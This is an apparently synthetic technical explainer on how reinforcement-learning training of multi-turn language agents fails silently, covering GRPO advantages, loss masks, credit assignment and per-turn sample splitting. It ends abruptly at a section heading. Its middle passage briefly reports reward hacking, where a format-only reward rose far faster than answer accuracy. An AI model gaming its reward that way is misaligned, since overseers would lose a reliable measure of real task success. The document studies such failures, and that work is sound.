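# Silent failures in reinforcement learning for multi-turn language agents: credit assignment, reward leakage and how to detect them

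## How reinforcement learning trains a multi-turn agent, and how it can fail without an error

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number (the reward), and training adjusts the system's parameters to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, divides its history into three overlapping phases. From 2022 developers trained chat models on human preferences, from 2023 they trained models to reason through problems whose answers a program can check, and from 2024 they trained agents, which are language models that call tools, read the results and act again.

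A training run for a multi-turn agent can finish without an error message, show a reward curve that rises roughly as expected, and still have taught the model the wrong thing. Understanding how this happens requires knowing what a single training step computes, so this section begins with one step on an example small enough to work through by hand.

### A code-repair agent

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then draws one according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The model is thus a rule for choosing the next token, called the *policy* and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.

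Suppose an agent has three turns to repair a bug in a code repository. A *turn* is one response from the agent, which ends when the environment (here the repository and its tools) replies. In turn 1, the agent chooses a log to read, and the environment returns it. In turn 2, the agent opens a file, and the environment returns the contents. In turn 3, the agent submits an edit, and the test suite runs. One complete attempt, including all turns and replies, is an *episode*, which many papers call a "trajectory". The tokens that the environment adds to the episode are *observation tokens*.

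Here are four episodes for the same bug. The last column holds the numbers that the training step will work out.

| Episode | Turn 1: log | Turn 2: file | Turn 3: edit | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | test log, shows the crash | faulty file | correct | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | build log, irrelevant | faulty file | correct | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | test log, shows the crash | faulty file | wrong | 0 | −1 |
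| 4 | build log, irrelevant | unrelated file | wrong | 0 | −1 |

### One training step

*Agentic RL*, Wolfe's overview for practitioners, describes training as an alternation between rollouts and policy updates. In a *rollout*, the software samples an episode from the current policy. It samples several episodes for each task, each in its own copy of the environment. Without separate copies, a correct edit to a repository in episode 1 could make the tests pass in episode 4. In *Interactive Structured Environment Scaling for Large Language Model Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search a large database of facts. They ran 440 steps, each with 64 questions and eight episodes per question, for a total of 512 episodes per step.

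Scoring is simple in the code-repair case. If the tests pass, the episode earns 1, otherwise 0.

The next operation turns rewards into advantages. It rests on the policy-gradient expression, which Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trace to the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

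$J$ is the expected reward, $x$ the task, $y$ the text the model wrote and $R$ the reward for $y$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The *baseline* $b$ is an estimate of the reward to expect before seeing $y$, and the difference $R-b$ is the *advantage*. The update makes the tokens of $y$ more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

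Subtracting a baseline $b$ does not change the average update, provided that $b$ does not depend on $y$. Probabilities sum to one, so $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$, and the baseline term averages to zero. The baseline does change how noisy the update is. If every repair attempt earned either 10 or 11 points, an update without a baseline would push the probabilities of all four episodes up strongly, and the useful information would be in the small difference between those large pushes.

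Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same task. It comes from the DeepSeekMath paper, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook, recounts. For a group of $G$ episodes with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$ the advantage of episode $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

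The rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. This uses the population standard deviation, the version given in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by three instead of four inside the square root gets ±0.87. Strictly speaking, the baseline depends slightly on $y$, because the mean includes $R_i$ itself. Before the division by the standard deviation, this shrinks the average gradient to $(G-1)/G$ of its size, three quarters here, without changing its direction.

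Dividing by the group's standard deviation is more of a problem because, as Lambert's book points out, it gives larger advantages to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. With one success among eight episodes, the success receives +2.65 and each failure −0.38, whereas an even split would give ±1. When all rewards in a group are equal, the numerator is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

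GRPO builds on an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. PPO usually takes its baseline from a *critic*, which learns to predict the reward still to come from a given point. The critic can be a second model or an extra output on the model being trained.

The last operation changes the weights. Leaving out PPO's limit, which GRPO keeps, and a penalty that holds the policy near its starting point, the update direction that Yu and colleagues use is, just after sampling,

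$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t})$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of episode $i$ and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before it. The numbers $m_{i,t}$ form the *loss mask*, a list of zeros and ones that says which tokens count. A token that the model wrote gets a one; the prompt and the observation tokens get zeros. $n_i$ is the number of ones in episode $i$.

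Suppose the prompt in the repair task takes 400 tokens, the agent's three turns take 60, 40 and 200, the log takes 900 and the file 1,500. The stored episode is then 3,100 tokens long, and the mask is one for the 300 tokens in the agent's turns. Each of those 300 tokens gets the same multiplier, $A_i$. The training software moves the weights slightly along $g$ and sends the new weights to the sampling software, and the next training step begins. In many systems the training and sampling software are separate programs; Yu and colleagues sampled with vLLM and trained with VeRL.

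### From one answer to a sequence of decisions

Most of these methods were developed for single-turn tasks, with one prompt, one answer and one score. Zhang and colleagues formalise that case as a decision problem with a horizon of one step. The model emits a response, the episode ends, and training maximises $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$, the expected score of the response $a$. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this a bandit setting, after the slot machine, where pulling the lever has no consequences beyond the payout. Wolfe treats each token as a separate action, but in the single-turn case this changes little in principle, because each action only appends a token to the text and nothing outside the model intervenes.

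With several turns the problem becomes sequential. Zhang and colleagues write the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at turn $t$, $a_t$ the model's action there, $T$ the number of turns and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The state now includes more than the text. An edit changes the repository, and the change persists whether or not the agent ever reads the file again. The agent sees only the part of this state that its tools return, so the formal name for the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process.

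The environment's contribution has a precise place in the mathematics. Let $h_t$ be the history before turn $t$ and $o_t$ the environment's reply. The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ is a product with two kinds of factor:

$$P(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\;P_{\text{env}}(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero and only the terms for the model's own tokens remain. The correct gradient therefore requires a loss mask that excludes the environment's tokens, although the mask may look optional in code. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) mask text-game observations this way in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, and Yu and colleagues mask search results.

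The two settings also differ considerably in length. Zhang puts a single piece of mathematical reasoning at roughly 500 to 30,000 tokens. The survey puts an agent's run at 10 to more than 100 turns, with a total that routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one set-up for repairing real software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The reward often still arrives only once, at the end. Wang and Ammanabrolu regard this delay as the central difficulty in carrying methods over to agents, because those methods assume that a reward directly follows the action that earned it.

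Code written for single-turn training leans on several assumptions of this sort, and it usually has no reason to state them:

- All text after the prompt is the model's own. In the repair task 2,400 of the 2,700 tokens after the prompt come from the environment. A program that computes the loss on everything after the prompt would mostly train the agent to write logs and source files.
- One score fits everything the model wrote. Episode 3 found the right log and the right file and then botched the edit, yet all its tokens receive −1. Episode 2 wasted a turn on an irrelevant log, and the choice of that log receives +1.
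- Each sample has the same prompt as the rest of its group. This holds at turn 1. By turn 2, episodes 1 and 3 have the test log in their context while episodes 2 and 4 have the build log, so their choices of file are answers to different questions. Long episodes strain the assumption further. Wolfe quotes the developers of the GLM-5.2 model, who summarised the context partway through long episodes and so cut them into varying numbers of training pieces; they gave up group comparisons for PPO with a critic.
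- The text stored is the text sampled. An agent framework may keep the conversation as text and convert it back into tokens for training, and the new tokens can differ from the ones that the model produced (retokenization drift). It may also drop text on the way. Yu and colleagues keep a rolling window of 28,672 tokens and cut the oldest turns, so late in a long episode the model chooses its action without seeing the beginning, and a trainer has to reproduce exactly that view.

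Breaking any of these assumptions leaves the program perfectly able to run.

### What counts as a silent failure

A *silent failure* is a fault that lets training run to the end with normal-looking curves while the model learns the wrong thing or nothing. Yu and colleagues use the term for the 23 defects they found when they audited their own training code. Li and colleagues trained agents with GRPO on a shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle, and training often collapsed abruptly. Such a collapse is not a silent failure, because it is obvious from the reward curve.

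*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines silent failure formally. Let $M$ be the measurements a team has in place, such as the loss, the reward curve and a benchmark score. A system in a failing state $s$ is "evaluation-blind" if every value in $M(s)$ falls within the range that a healthy system would produce. Under this definition, whether a fault is silent depends on both the fault and the measurements, so the same bug can be silent for one team and obvious to another. Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if an available measurement would have exposed the fault but nobody had deployed it, and structural if no function of the available signals could have exposed it.

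Bajaj's main training example concerns TRL, a widely used open-source library from Hugging Face. GRPO uses the *importance ratio* of each token, which is its probability under the model being updated divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. A faulty line in one correction term replaced each token's ratio with the average over the sequence. If two tokens have ratios 0.5 and 1.5, both become 1.0 and neither is corrected. In Bajaj's account, the loss fell and the policy seemed to improve, and nobody noticed the mistake until a contributor compared the code with the published DeepSeek-V3 specification. Bajaj classes this as structural blindness, which seems right for the training curves, but a two-token test with the answer worked out by hand from the specification would have exposed the faulty line before any run started.

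Correct code can have the same problem if the reward measures something other than success at the task. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer questions about charts but rewarded only the format of the answer. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. This is more or less expected when the reward ignores whether the answer is correct, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice, but it shows how much faster the reward can rise than the skill it is supposed to measure. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a self-published account of runs on one or a few processors, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

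Silent failures in reinforcement learning predate language-model agents. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats them as a defining feature of research on reinforcement learning with neural networks. It cites 2018 work in which a different random seed or implementation detail was enough to change an experiment's conclusion.

### Why nothing raises an exception

A program raises an exception when it attempts an operation it cannot carry out, such as multiplying arrays whose shapes do not match. The training step requires only token numbers, a mask and advantages of compatible shapes, and automatic differentiation returns a gradient for any such arrays.

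Suppose a batching error shifts the advantages in the repair example by one row, so that episodes 1 to 4 receive −1, +1, +1, −1. The advantages still have mean zero and standard deviation one, and a check on their range would also pass. But the update now encourages one success and one failure and discourages one of each, so the advantages in this group are uncorrelated with the rewards. If the error leaves the agent nothing to learn from, the reward curve stays flat, as it can when the task is hard.

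The loss doesn't help here either. In ordinary supervised training, the loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers, so a falling loss means the predictions are getting closer. In GRPO, every importance ratio equals 1 just after sampling, so the loss (apart from the penalty term) is minus the average advantage, which is $-(1+1-1-1)/4 = 0$. It would also be zero for a policy that solved one task in eight, because the formula for $A_i$ subtracts the mean reward, whatever its value.

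The reward curve does carry information, but a partly wrong gradient can make it rise. If $g$ is the correct gradient, $\hat g$ the one that the faulty program computes and $\eta$ the step size, then for small steps

$$J(\theta+\eta\hat g) - J(\theta) \approx \eta\; g\cdot\hat g$$

which is positive whenever the angle between the two is below 90 degrees. At 60 degrees the faulty update still yields half the improvement of a correct one of the same length. A capable pretrained model makes the fault harder to spot, since it can already do much of the task and a rough push in the right direction brings out skills that it has.

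For instance, a length limit might cut the end off every stored episode, so that turn 3 of the repair task never reaches the trainer. Suppose the agent initially finds the faulty file in 50% of episodes and then writes a correct edit in 40% of those, so it succeeds in 20% of episodes overall. Turns 1 and 2 still receive a gradient, so the agent might learn to find the file 90% of the time while its editing does not improve. Success would then rise to 36%. A dashboard would show a smooth curve and an 80% relative improvement, with no sign that the agent had received no training in editing code.

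Something similar can happen without any bug. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) studied agents built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in two tasks that required gathering information over several turns. During training, the episode reward rose, but the measured informativeness of the agents' actions levelled off or declined. According to the paper, the agents made such poor use of the information they gathered that informative actions earned hardly more reward than uninformative ones, so a reward for the final outcome did little to encourage informative actions.

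## Giving a whole episode one score

In the code-repair example, every token the model wrote in an episode received the same advantage, regardless of the turn. This is called *episode-level credit*. It is the simplest way to use GRPO for a multi-turn agent because it uses the formula for single answers unchanged.

Episode 3 failed only because of its edit, but its advantage of −1 also lowers the probability of the 60 tokens the agent used to choose the test log. Taken alone, this episode makes the agent less likely to start well.

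### What averaging corrects, and what it costs

Episode 1 also began with the test log, but it received +1, so the two episodes' effects on that choice cancel. Of the two episodes that began with the build log, one succeeded and one failed, so the agent learns nothing from these four episodes about which log to read.

More episodes would reveal the difference. Suppose the agent picks each log half the time, and repairs the bug in 60% of the episodes that begin with the test log and 40% of those that begin with the build log. In a large group, the mean reward and standard deviation are then both 0.5, so a success still gets +1 and a failure −1. Choosing the test log gets +1 in 60% of its episodes and −1 in the rest, which averages to +0.2. Choosing the build log averages −0.2. On average, training therefore makes the agent more likely to choose the test log, even though 40% of the episodes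 that begin with it lower that probability.

The price is the number of episodes. In a group of eight, with four episodes for each log, the test log comes out ahead 59% of the time. The two logs tie in 23% of such groups, and in 17% the update favours the build log. It takes about 96 episodes before a gap of 20 percentage points is twice its standard error. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a choice that moves the success rate from 49% to 51% needs about 10,000. (Training doesn't wait for an answer before each step. It takes many small steps and lets the errors cancel across them, but it still has to sample the episodes.)

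Most of this noise comes from turns 2 and 3. The correctness of the agent's later edit depends little on which log it chose, but determines whether training makes that choice more or less likely.

### Noise or a different objective

The cancellation in the example is an instance of a general identity. Let $Q(h_t,a)$ be the expected final reward if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h_t$, and $V(h_t)$ the average of $Q$ over the actions that the policy might choose there. Then

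$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\,\big|\,h_t\big]=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)\,\big[Q(h_t,a)-V(h_t)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)$$

The left side uses only the score of the whole episode. The bracket on the right is the advantage of that single turn, or how much the action changed the expected reward. The two sides are equal because neither $b$ nor $V(h_t)$ depends on the action, so their contributions to the gradient average to zero. With a proper baseline, episode-level credit therefore gives each turn the correct gradient on average, but its estimates have high variance.

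The identity still holds after the episodes in a group diverge, so a poorly fitting baseline adds noise to the gradient but does not bias it. Once the agent in episode 4 has opened the unrelated file, no edit can make the episode succeed, and the group mean of 0.5 is a poor forecast of its reward. But every edit the agent might write would receive the same advantage of −1, so the updates from turn 3 cancel on average over many such episodes.

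A "proper" baseline must not depend on the episode it is applied to. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, meet this condition by comparing each episode with the mean of the others in its group:

$$A_k = R_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq k}R_i$$

For the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, subtracting the mean of the other three rewards from each reward gives +0.67 for each success and −0.67 for each failure. The other episodes are independent samples, so the policy gradient estimate is unbiased.

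GRPO's further step, dividing by the group's standard deviation, does more than add noise. Take a task with a 0/1 reward that the agent solves with probability $p$. In a large group the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the average update for the task becomes

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

Training now maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the tasks, where $p$ is the success rate on a task, instead of the average of $p$. With only one task, the best policy is the same either way, because the function rises with $p$. The change matters when improving on one task lowers success on another, because a task with a 1% success rate gets five times the weight of one at 50%, however many episodes are sampled.

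Dividing by $n$, the number of tokens the agent wrote, also changes the objective. With the baseline $b$ held fixed, the update then follows the gradient of the average of $(R-b)/n$, which is highest when successes are short and failures are long.

Papers on agent training often treat these two problems as one, though the remedies differ. In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) counted steps early in training on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. About 22.0% of the steps in failed episodes made progress towards the goal, and about 65.3% of the steps in successful episodes did not. They conclude that episode-level credit is fundamentally misaligned with multi-turn tasks. Their figures show how often the update for a single step has the wrong sign, which is a matter of variance. The same is true of Zhang's complaint that one wrong tool call at turn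 3 brings the same penalty on dozens of correct later actions.

Chen and colleagues' objection to dividing by the standard deviation, on the other hand, concerns the objective. They trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of nine simulated consumer apps such as email and payments. Their method completed 71.3% of the ordinary test tasks without the division and 61.9% with it. They suspect the division lowered the score by giving extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks. The figures come from repeated evaluations of one checkpoint per method, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

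### Signal dilution

How high the variance gets depends on how often the choice of action affects the final reward. In the ICML workshop paper *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) call a turn *routine* if every action the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of final rewards. Any other turn is *critical*. In their example, a coding agent that has decided to inspect the test failures can run the full suite, run just the failing test or read a cached log, and its chance of fixing the bug is nearly the same whichever it chooses. Turn 3 of episode 4, where all edits fail, is routine too. The *decision density* $\rho$ is the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns.

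Writing $u_t$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$, they split the gradient from one episode into two sums:

$$\hat g = A\sum_{t\ \text{critical}}u_t \;+\; A\sum_{t\ \text{routine}}u_t$$

The second sum averages to zero over many episodes, but in any one episode it is a random vector whose variance grows with the number of routine turns. Pernot and Retault call this *signal dilution*. A perfect critic would eliminate the second sum by giving every routine turn an advantage of exactly zero.

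Suppose two of an episode's 50 turns are critical, a fraction $\rho = 0.04$. If each turn contributes variance $v$, the gradient has variance $50v$ with episode-level credit and $2v$ with perfect turn-level credit. The average gradient is the same in both cases, so the signal-to-noise ratio (the size of the average gradient divided by its standard deviation) is $\sqrt{50/2} = \rho^{-1/2} = 5$ times higher with turn-level credit. Averaging over $N$ episodes reduces noise by a factor of $\sqrt N$, so episode-level credit needs 25 times as many episodes to reach the same ratio.

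According to the theorem, adding routine turns to a fixed set of critical ones increases the advantage of turn-level credit in proportion to $\rho^{-1/2}$, with a constant that depends on the task. The factor of 5 is therefore relative to the same task with no routine turns. Length alone isn't the problem, because turn-level credit gains little extra advantage in a long episode where most turns matter.

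The result rests on several assumptions:

- The critical part of the task stays the same as the episode gets longer. Its signal neither vanishes nor explodes.
- The agent still varies its behaviour on routine turns. If it always runs the tests with the same command, the gradient there is close to zero and adds hardly any noise. Policies tend towards this late in training.
- Episodes in a group don't all earn the same reward.
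- Routine turns are exactly routine, and the critic is perfect.

When the agent stops varying its routine turns, or groups tie, the episode-level noise grows more slowly and the gap shrinks. The gap also shrinks when turns are only approximately routine or the critic makes errors, because both add noise to the critic's signal. Pernot and Retault therefore treat $\rho^{-1/2}$ as an upper limit on what a critic can gain. If the critic's errors are random and add noise $\sigma^2$ per turn, the factor becomes roughly $1/\sqrt{\rho+\sigma^2}$. At $\rho=0.04$, noise of 0.04 lowers the factor from 5 to 3.5, and noise of 0.25 lowers it to 1.9. A critic with systematic errors can do worse and push the policy in a wrong direction.

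They tested the law in an artificial environment, *Diluted Doors*. The agent, a transformer with about 30,000 parameters, chooses among four doors four times, and its reward is the fraction of correct choices. Between choices it takes up to 50 routine turns, in which its route makes no difference. At the start of training, with an exact critic, the fitted exponent was −0.508, compared with a predicted −0.5. The ratio was 2.30 with no routine turns and 17.41 at $\rho = 1/51$.

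Turn-level credit sped up actual training far less than it improved the signal-to-noise ratio. With no routine turns, both methods took about 77 steps to reach a mean reward of 0.9. At $\rho=1/51$, turn-level credit had a 17-fold advantage in signal-to-noise ratio but reached that reward in roughly half the steps, about 102 against 225 for episode-level credit. Step counts overstate even this advantage if the main expense is running episodes, because they leave out the critic's sampling. The critic sampled eight fresh continuations from every state visited, or about 1,600 partial episodes for an episode of 204 turns. Pernot and Retault did not test language-model agents, and they note that the decision density of real agents is still unknown.

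In successful ALFWorld episodes, 35% of steps made progress, but this figure doesn't measure decision density. A step that makes no progress may still be critical, for instance if it uses up the step limit or breaks something the agent needs later.

### What a run looks like

The main symptom is slow learning. The reward rises less than expected for the number of episodes, or it stays flat for a long time. The reward curve looks the same when the task is hard or the learning rate is too low.

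Another possible symptom is that an agent uses a tool less over time even though the tool helps. Suppose an agent consults the documentation in 5% of its episodes, and succeeds in 30% of those and 20% of the rest. On average, the updates make look-ups more likely. But in a group of eight episodes, there is about a two in three chance that none contains a look-up. When exactly one does, there is a 70% chance that it failed, in which case the update makes look-ups less likely (or leaves their probability unchanged, if the whole group failed). Successful look-ups are rarer but raise the probability by more, which is why the average effect is positive. If a run of failures comes first, though, the agent looks things up even less often, which leaves fewer episodes that could correct the mistake.

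This prediction comes from arithmetic, and at least one well-documented run contradicts it. In the AppWorld training by Chen and colleagues, the agent learned better habits for individual turns from a single score per episode. Its documentation look-ups rose from 3.0 to 4.7 per episode. It also gave up after failed calls about a third as often, and invented placeholder values such as dummy passwords about a sixth as often.

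Useless turns, like the one spent on the irrelevant log in episode 2, can also persist. If such a detour never affects the outcome, its true advantage is zero, so training has no consistent tendency to remove it and its frequency drifts with the noise. Episode-level credit is only partly to blame, because a perfect critic would also assign the detour zero advantage and leave it in place. The reward doesn't penalise wasted turns. Cheng and colleagues' method favours direct routes by discounting the reward according to the distance from the goal, which again changes the objective. A tight turn limit has some of the same effect, since a detour then uses up a turn the agent may need.

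### The case for keeping one score

Episode-level credit needs no critic, which for a large model can mean training and tuning a second network of similar size. It also takes less code, which leaves fewer places for bugs. When the only reward comes at the end, it is the textbook method. A standard way to reduce noise in reinforcement learning is to credit each action only with the rewards that come after it. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage, Not Targeting* that with a single final reward, this credit is the same for every turn.

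The AppWorld run is probably the best evidence that one score per episode can be enough. Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 72 tasks, with six episodes per task and up to 40 interactions in each. The reward was the share of unit tests passed at the end. Completion of the ordinary test tasks rose from 39.2% to 71.3%. OpenAI's o1 model, without such training, completed 61.9%, and PPO with a learned critic reached 50.8%. The PPO result is weak evidence about critics in general, because Chen and colleagues report that the critic version needed more tuning and trained less stably.

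Chen and colleagues also gave each episode a single advantage and varied only the unit over which they computed the importance ratio. The agent scored 53.3% with whole episodes, 64.1% with turns and 71.3% with tokens. Credit assignment was the same in all three cases, so an agent with episode-level credit can do badly because of the unit chosen for the ratio.

Wang and Ammanabrolu used GRPO to train an agent on SWE-Gym, a collection of real software repairs, with up to 40 tool calls per episode. They compared two runs, both of which gave each episode one number as its reward. The agent's score on held-out tasks rose from 4% to 22% when the reward was the share of unit tests passed, but was only 4.2% when the agent had to pass every test to earn a reward. The difference is large, though there were only 25 held-out tasks.

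Their experiments on TextWorld, a text adventure game, show where the approach becomes less effective. RLOO is the leave-one-out method with one score per episode, and the entries are success rates.

| Model and quest | Untrained | GRPO | RLOO | PPO with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4 steps | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 1.5B, 8 steps | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 7B, 4 steps | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
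| 7B, 8 steps | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model on four-step quests, giving the whole episode one score worked as well as using a critic. On eight-step quests it did clearly worse, although those quests also had more rooms and objects. Wang and Ammanabrolu classify PPO and GRPO as biased and RLOO as unbiased, and they recommend the biased methods. Their table supports this only for PPO. GRPO did worse than RLOO in three of the four rows and was ahead by 0.02 in the other, where neither had learned anything. Both use a single score per episode, so credit assignment can't explain the gap. The gap is consistent with the AppWorld result on dividing by the standard deviation, though the two methods may have differed in other settings.

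Zhou and colleagues make the strongest argument for one score by testing a natural alternative, crediting only the turns that visibly made progress. They used the retail part of τ²-bench, where an agent serves customers by looking up and changing database records, and trained several copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same batch of episodes. One copy received the episode's advantage on every turn, another only on turns that had moved the database towards its correct final state, and a third only on randomly chosen turns. On held-out checks, the model scored 0.522 before training, 0.563 with credit on every turn, 0.510 with progress-based credit and 0.513 with random credit.

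Their explanation is that progress-based credit covers too few turns. In 98% of episodes, all the measurable progress fell on a single turn, the final write to the database. But a successful exchange takes a chain of five to eight tool calls, and most of these only read data. The agent can't exchange an order it hasn't looked up, yet the look-up gets no credit. Progress-based credit is therefore biased in the sense used above, because it removes the gradient from turns that matter.

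The experiment's main comparison covers only one policy update, over five random seeds (four for random credit), because after one update the copies would begin to collect different data. It also tests only fixed rules for moving credit around, not a learned critic. Zhou and colleagues take the similar scores of progress-based and random credit as a sign that concentrating credit does harm wherever the credit lands, but the two could fail for different reasons. If the software draws the random turn afresh for each episode, random credit pushes the policy in nearly the same direction as uniform credit on average, but with more noise.

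The finding came from only five seeds, but it has held up in further tests. On another benchmark, BFCL V3, with a tool-use model from the Llama family, concentrated credit scored 0.048 below uniform credit over 32 seeds. When another test kept total credit per episode equal, the deficit was 0.048 with credit on one turn and 0.017 with credit on the turns visible to the checker. The deficit disappeared when every tool call received a share of the credit.

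In the retail experiment, a copy trained with uniform credit but only a 0/1 reward for success ended at 0.484, below the untrained model. A three-level reward (0, 0.5 or 1) recovered 96% of what the fully graded reward gained over the 0/1 reward. Together with the SWE-Gym result, this suggests that a team with a stalled run should check how much information the score contains before considering how to divide it among turns.

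Zhou and colleagues and Pernot and Retault are plausibly describing different tasks, which would explain why they may seem to disagree. A look-up is a critical turn if the agent sometimes skips it and fails without it. A service task that consists mostly of such calls has a high decision density, and the theory also predicts little gain from a critic there. A software task in which the agent spends 60 turns listing directories and rerunning tests may have a low decision density.

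Pernot and Retault suggest probing, which means trying alternative actions at a given turn and comparing how the episodes end. Like training, this requires many samples. Telling a 60% success rate from a 40% one takes about 96 continuations, so checking one pair of actions at each turn of a 50-turn episode would take about 4,800.

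## Splitting an episode into separate training samples

Copying one score to every turn is easy when the training software stores an episode as a single long sequence. Many frameworks instead store each call to the model as a separate sample, with everything the model read as the prompt and the turn it wrote as the response. An eight-turn episode then becomes eight samples, and the software has to determine a score for each.

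### Why frameworks store calls separately

Training on an episode as a single sequence works only if each turn adds to the end of the history and leaves the rest unchanged. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for GRPO in the TRL library, requires that appending a tool's reply leave the text of earlier messages unchanged when training with tools. Agents on long tasks often can't meet this requirement. rLLM's *RL Algorithms for Agents*, which documents an open-source training framework, distinguishes agents that keep their full history from agents whose history would overflow the model's context limit. The second kind works from a summary, so the prompt at turn 20 may contain almost nothing that the model read at turn 3.

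Other agents call the model through a web interface. A program built with a toolkit such as LangChain assembles its own prompts, and the training side receives a list of calls. Agent Lightning, a Microsoft Research project for training such agents, treats each call as a separate sample instead of joining them, according to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*. This lets the agent summarise its history or hand work to other agents.

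The probability of an episode contains one factor $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ per turn, and a sample holds exactly one of these factors, with the history $h_t$ as its prompt and the action $a_t$ as its response. Adding up the gradients of the samples therefore gives the gradient of the episode:

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log P(\tau)=\sum_t (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Code written for one prompt and one answer can compute each term without modification. The loss mask is also correct, because tool output is now always part of a prompt.

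Splitting an episode increases the number of tokens to process, because each sample's prompt repeats what came before. The code-repair episode took 3,100 tokens as one sequence, but as three samples it takes 4,960 (460, 1,400 and 3,100). With 64 turns of equal length, the total would be about 32 times that of the single sequence, unless the agent shortens its history or the software reuses the shared beginnings.

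With one score per episode, the sum over an episode's samples is correct only if every sample has the same advantage and every token has the same weight. Code written for single-turn training doesn't need to ensure either condition, because each episode is one sample.

### How the score reaches the samples

rLLM offers two methods. With *advantage broadcasting*, the software compares only the final samples of the episodes in a group, using the reward at the end, and copies each result to the earlier samples of the same episode. This reproduces episode-level credit. With *per-step grouping*, every turn has its own reward, and the software compares all the first turns with each other, then all the second turns, and so on. rLLM recommends per-step grouping for agents that repeat the same kind of step, such as one that writes a program and then revises it, because a test can score each version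 separately.

The framework's developers plan to retire the per-step mode, and their newer trainer will let users define the grouping. Agent Lightning also lets users supply their own credit assignment. This flexibility is useful, but each team then writes its own grouping code, and a mistake there still produces advantages of a plausible size.

A group of four episodes on the same task illustrates four such mistakes. Two episodes succeed in 2 turns each and earn a reward of 1, and the other two fail after 8 turns each and earn 0. The correct advantage is +1 for every turn of the successful episodes and −1 for every turn of the failed ones.

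### A reward that stops at the last turn

The environment returns its reward after the final turn. If the software attaches the reward to that turn's sample and fills in zeros for the rest, a zero can mean either "no reward yet" or "failed".

Two of the 20 samples now have reward 1. If the software compares all 20 together, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The last turn of each successful episode receives +3, and the other 18 samples, including the opening turns of both successful episodes, receive −0.33.

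The penalty on early turns is slightly larger when they lead to success than when they lead to failure, because an episode's own success raises the group mean. If only one of the short episodes had succeeded, for example, the mean would have been 0.05 and the penalty −0.23. An advantage that is the same for every action cancels on average, but this small difference does not, so training makes good openings less likely. The effect shrinks as the group grows, leaving only noise.

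The reward curve can still rise, as it did when a length limit cut off the end of every episode, but here only the editing improves. If the agent still finds the faulty file in half its episodes but writes a correct edit in 90% of those instead of 40%, overall success rises from 20% to 45%.

### Scoring each turn on its immediate reward

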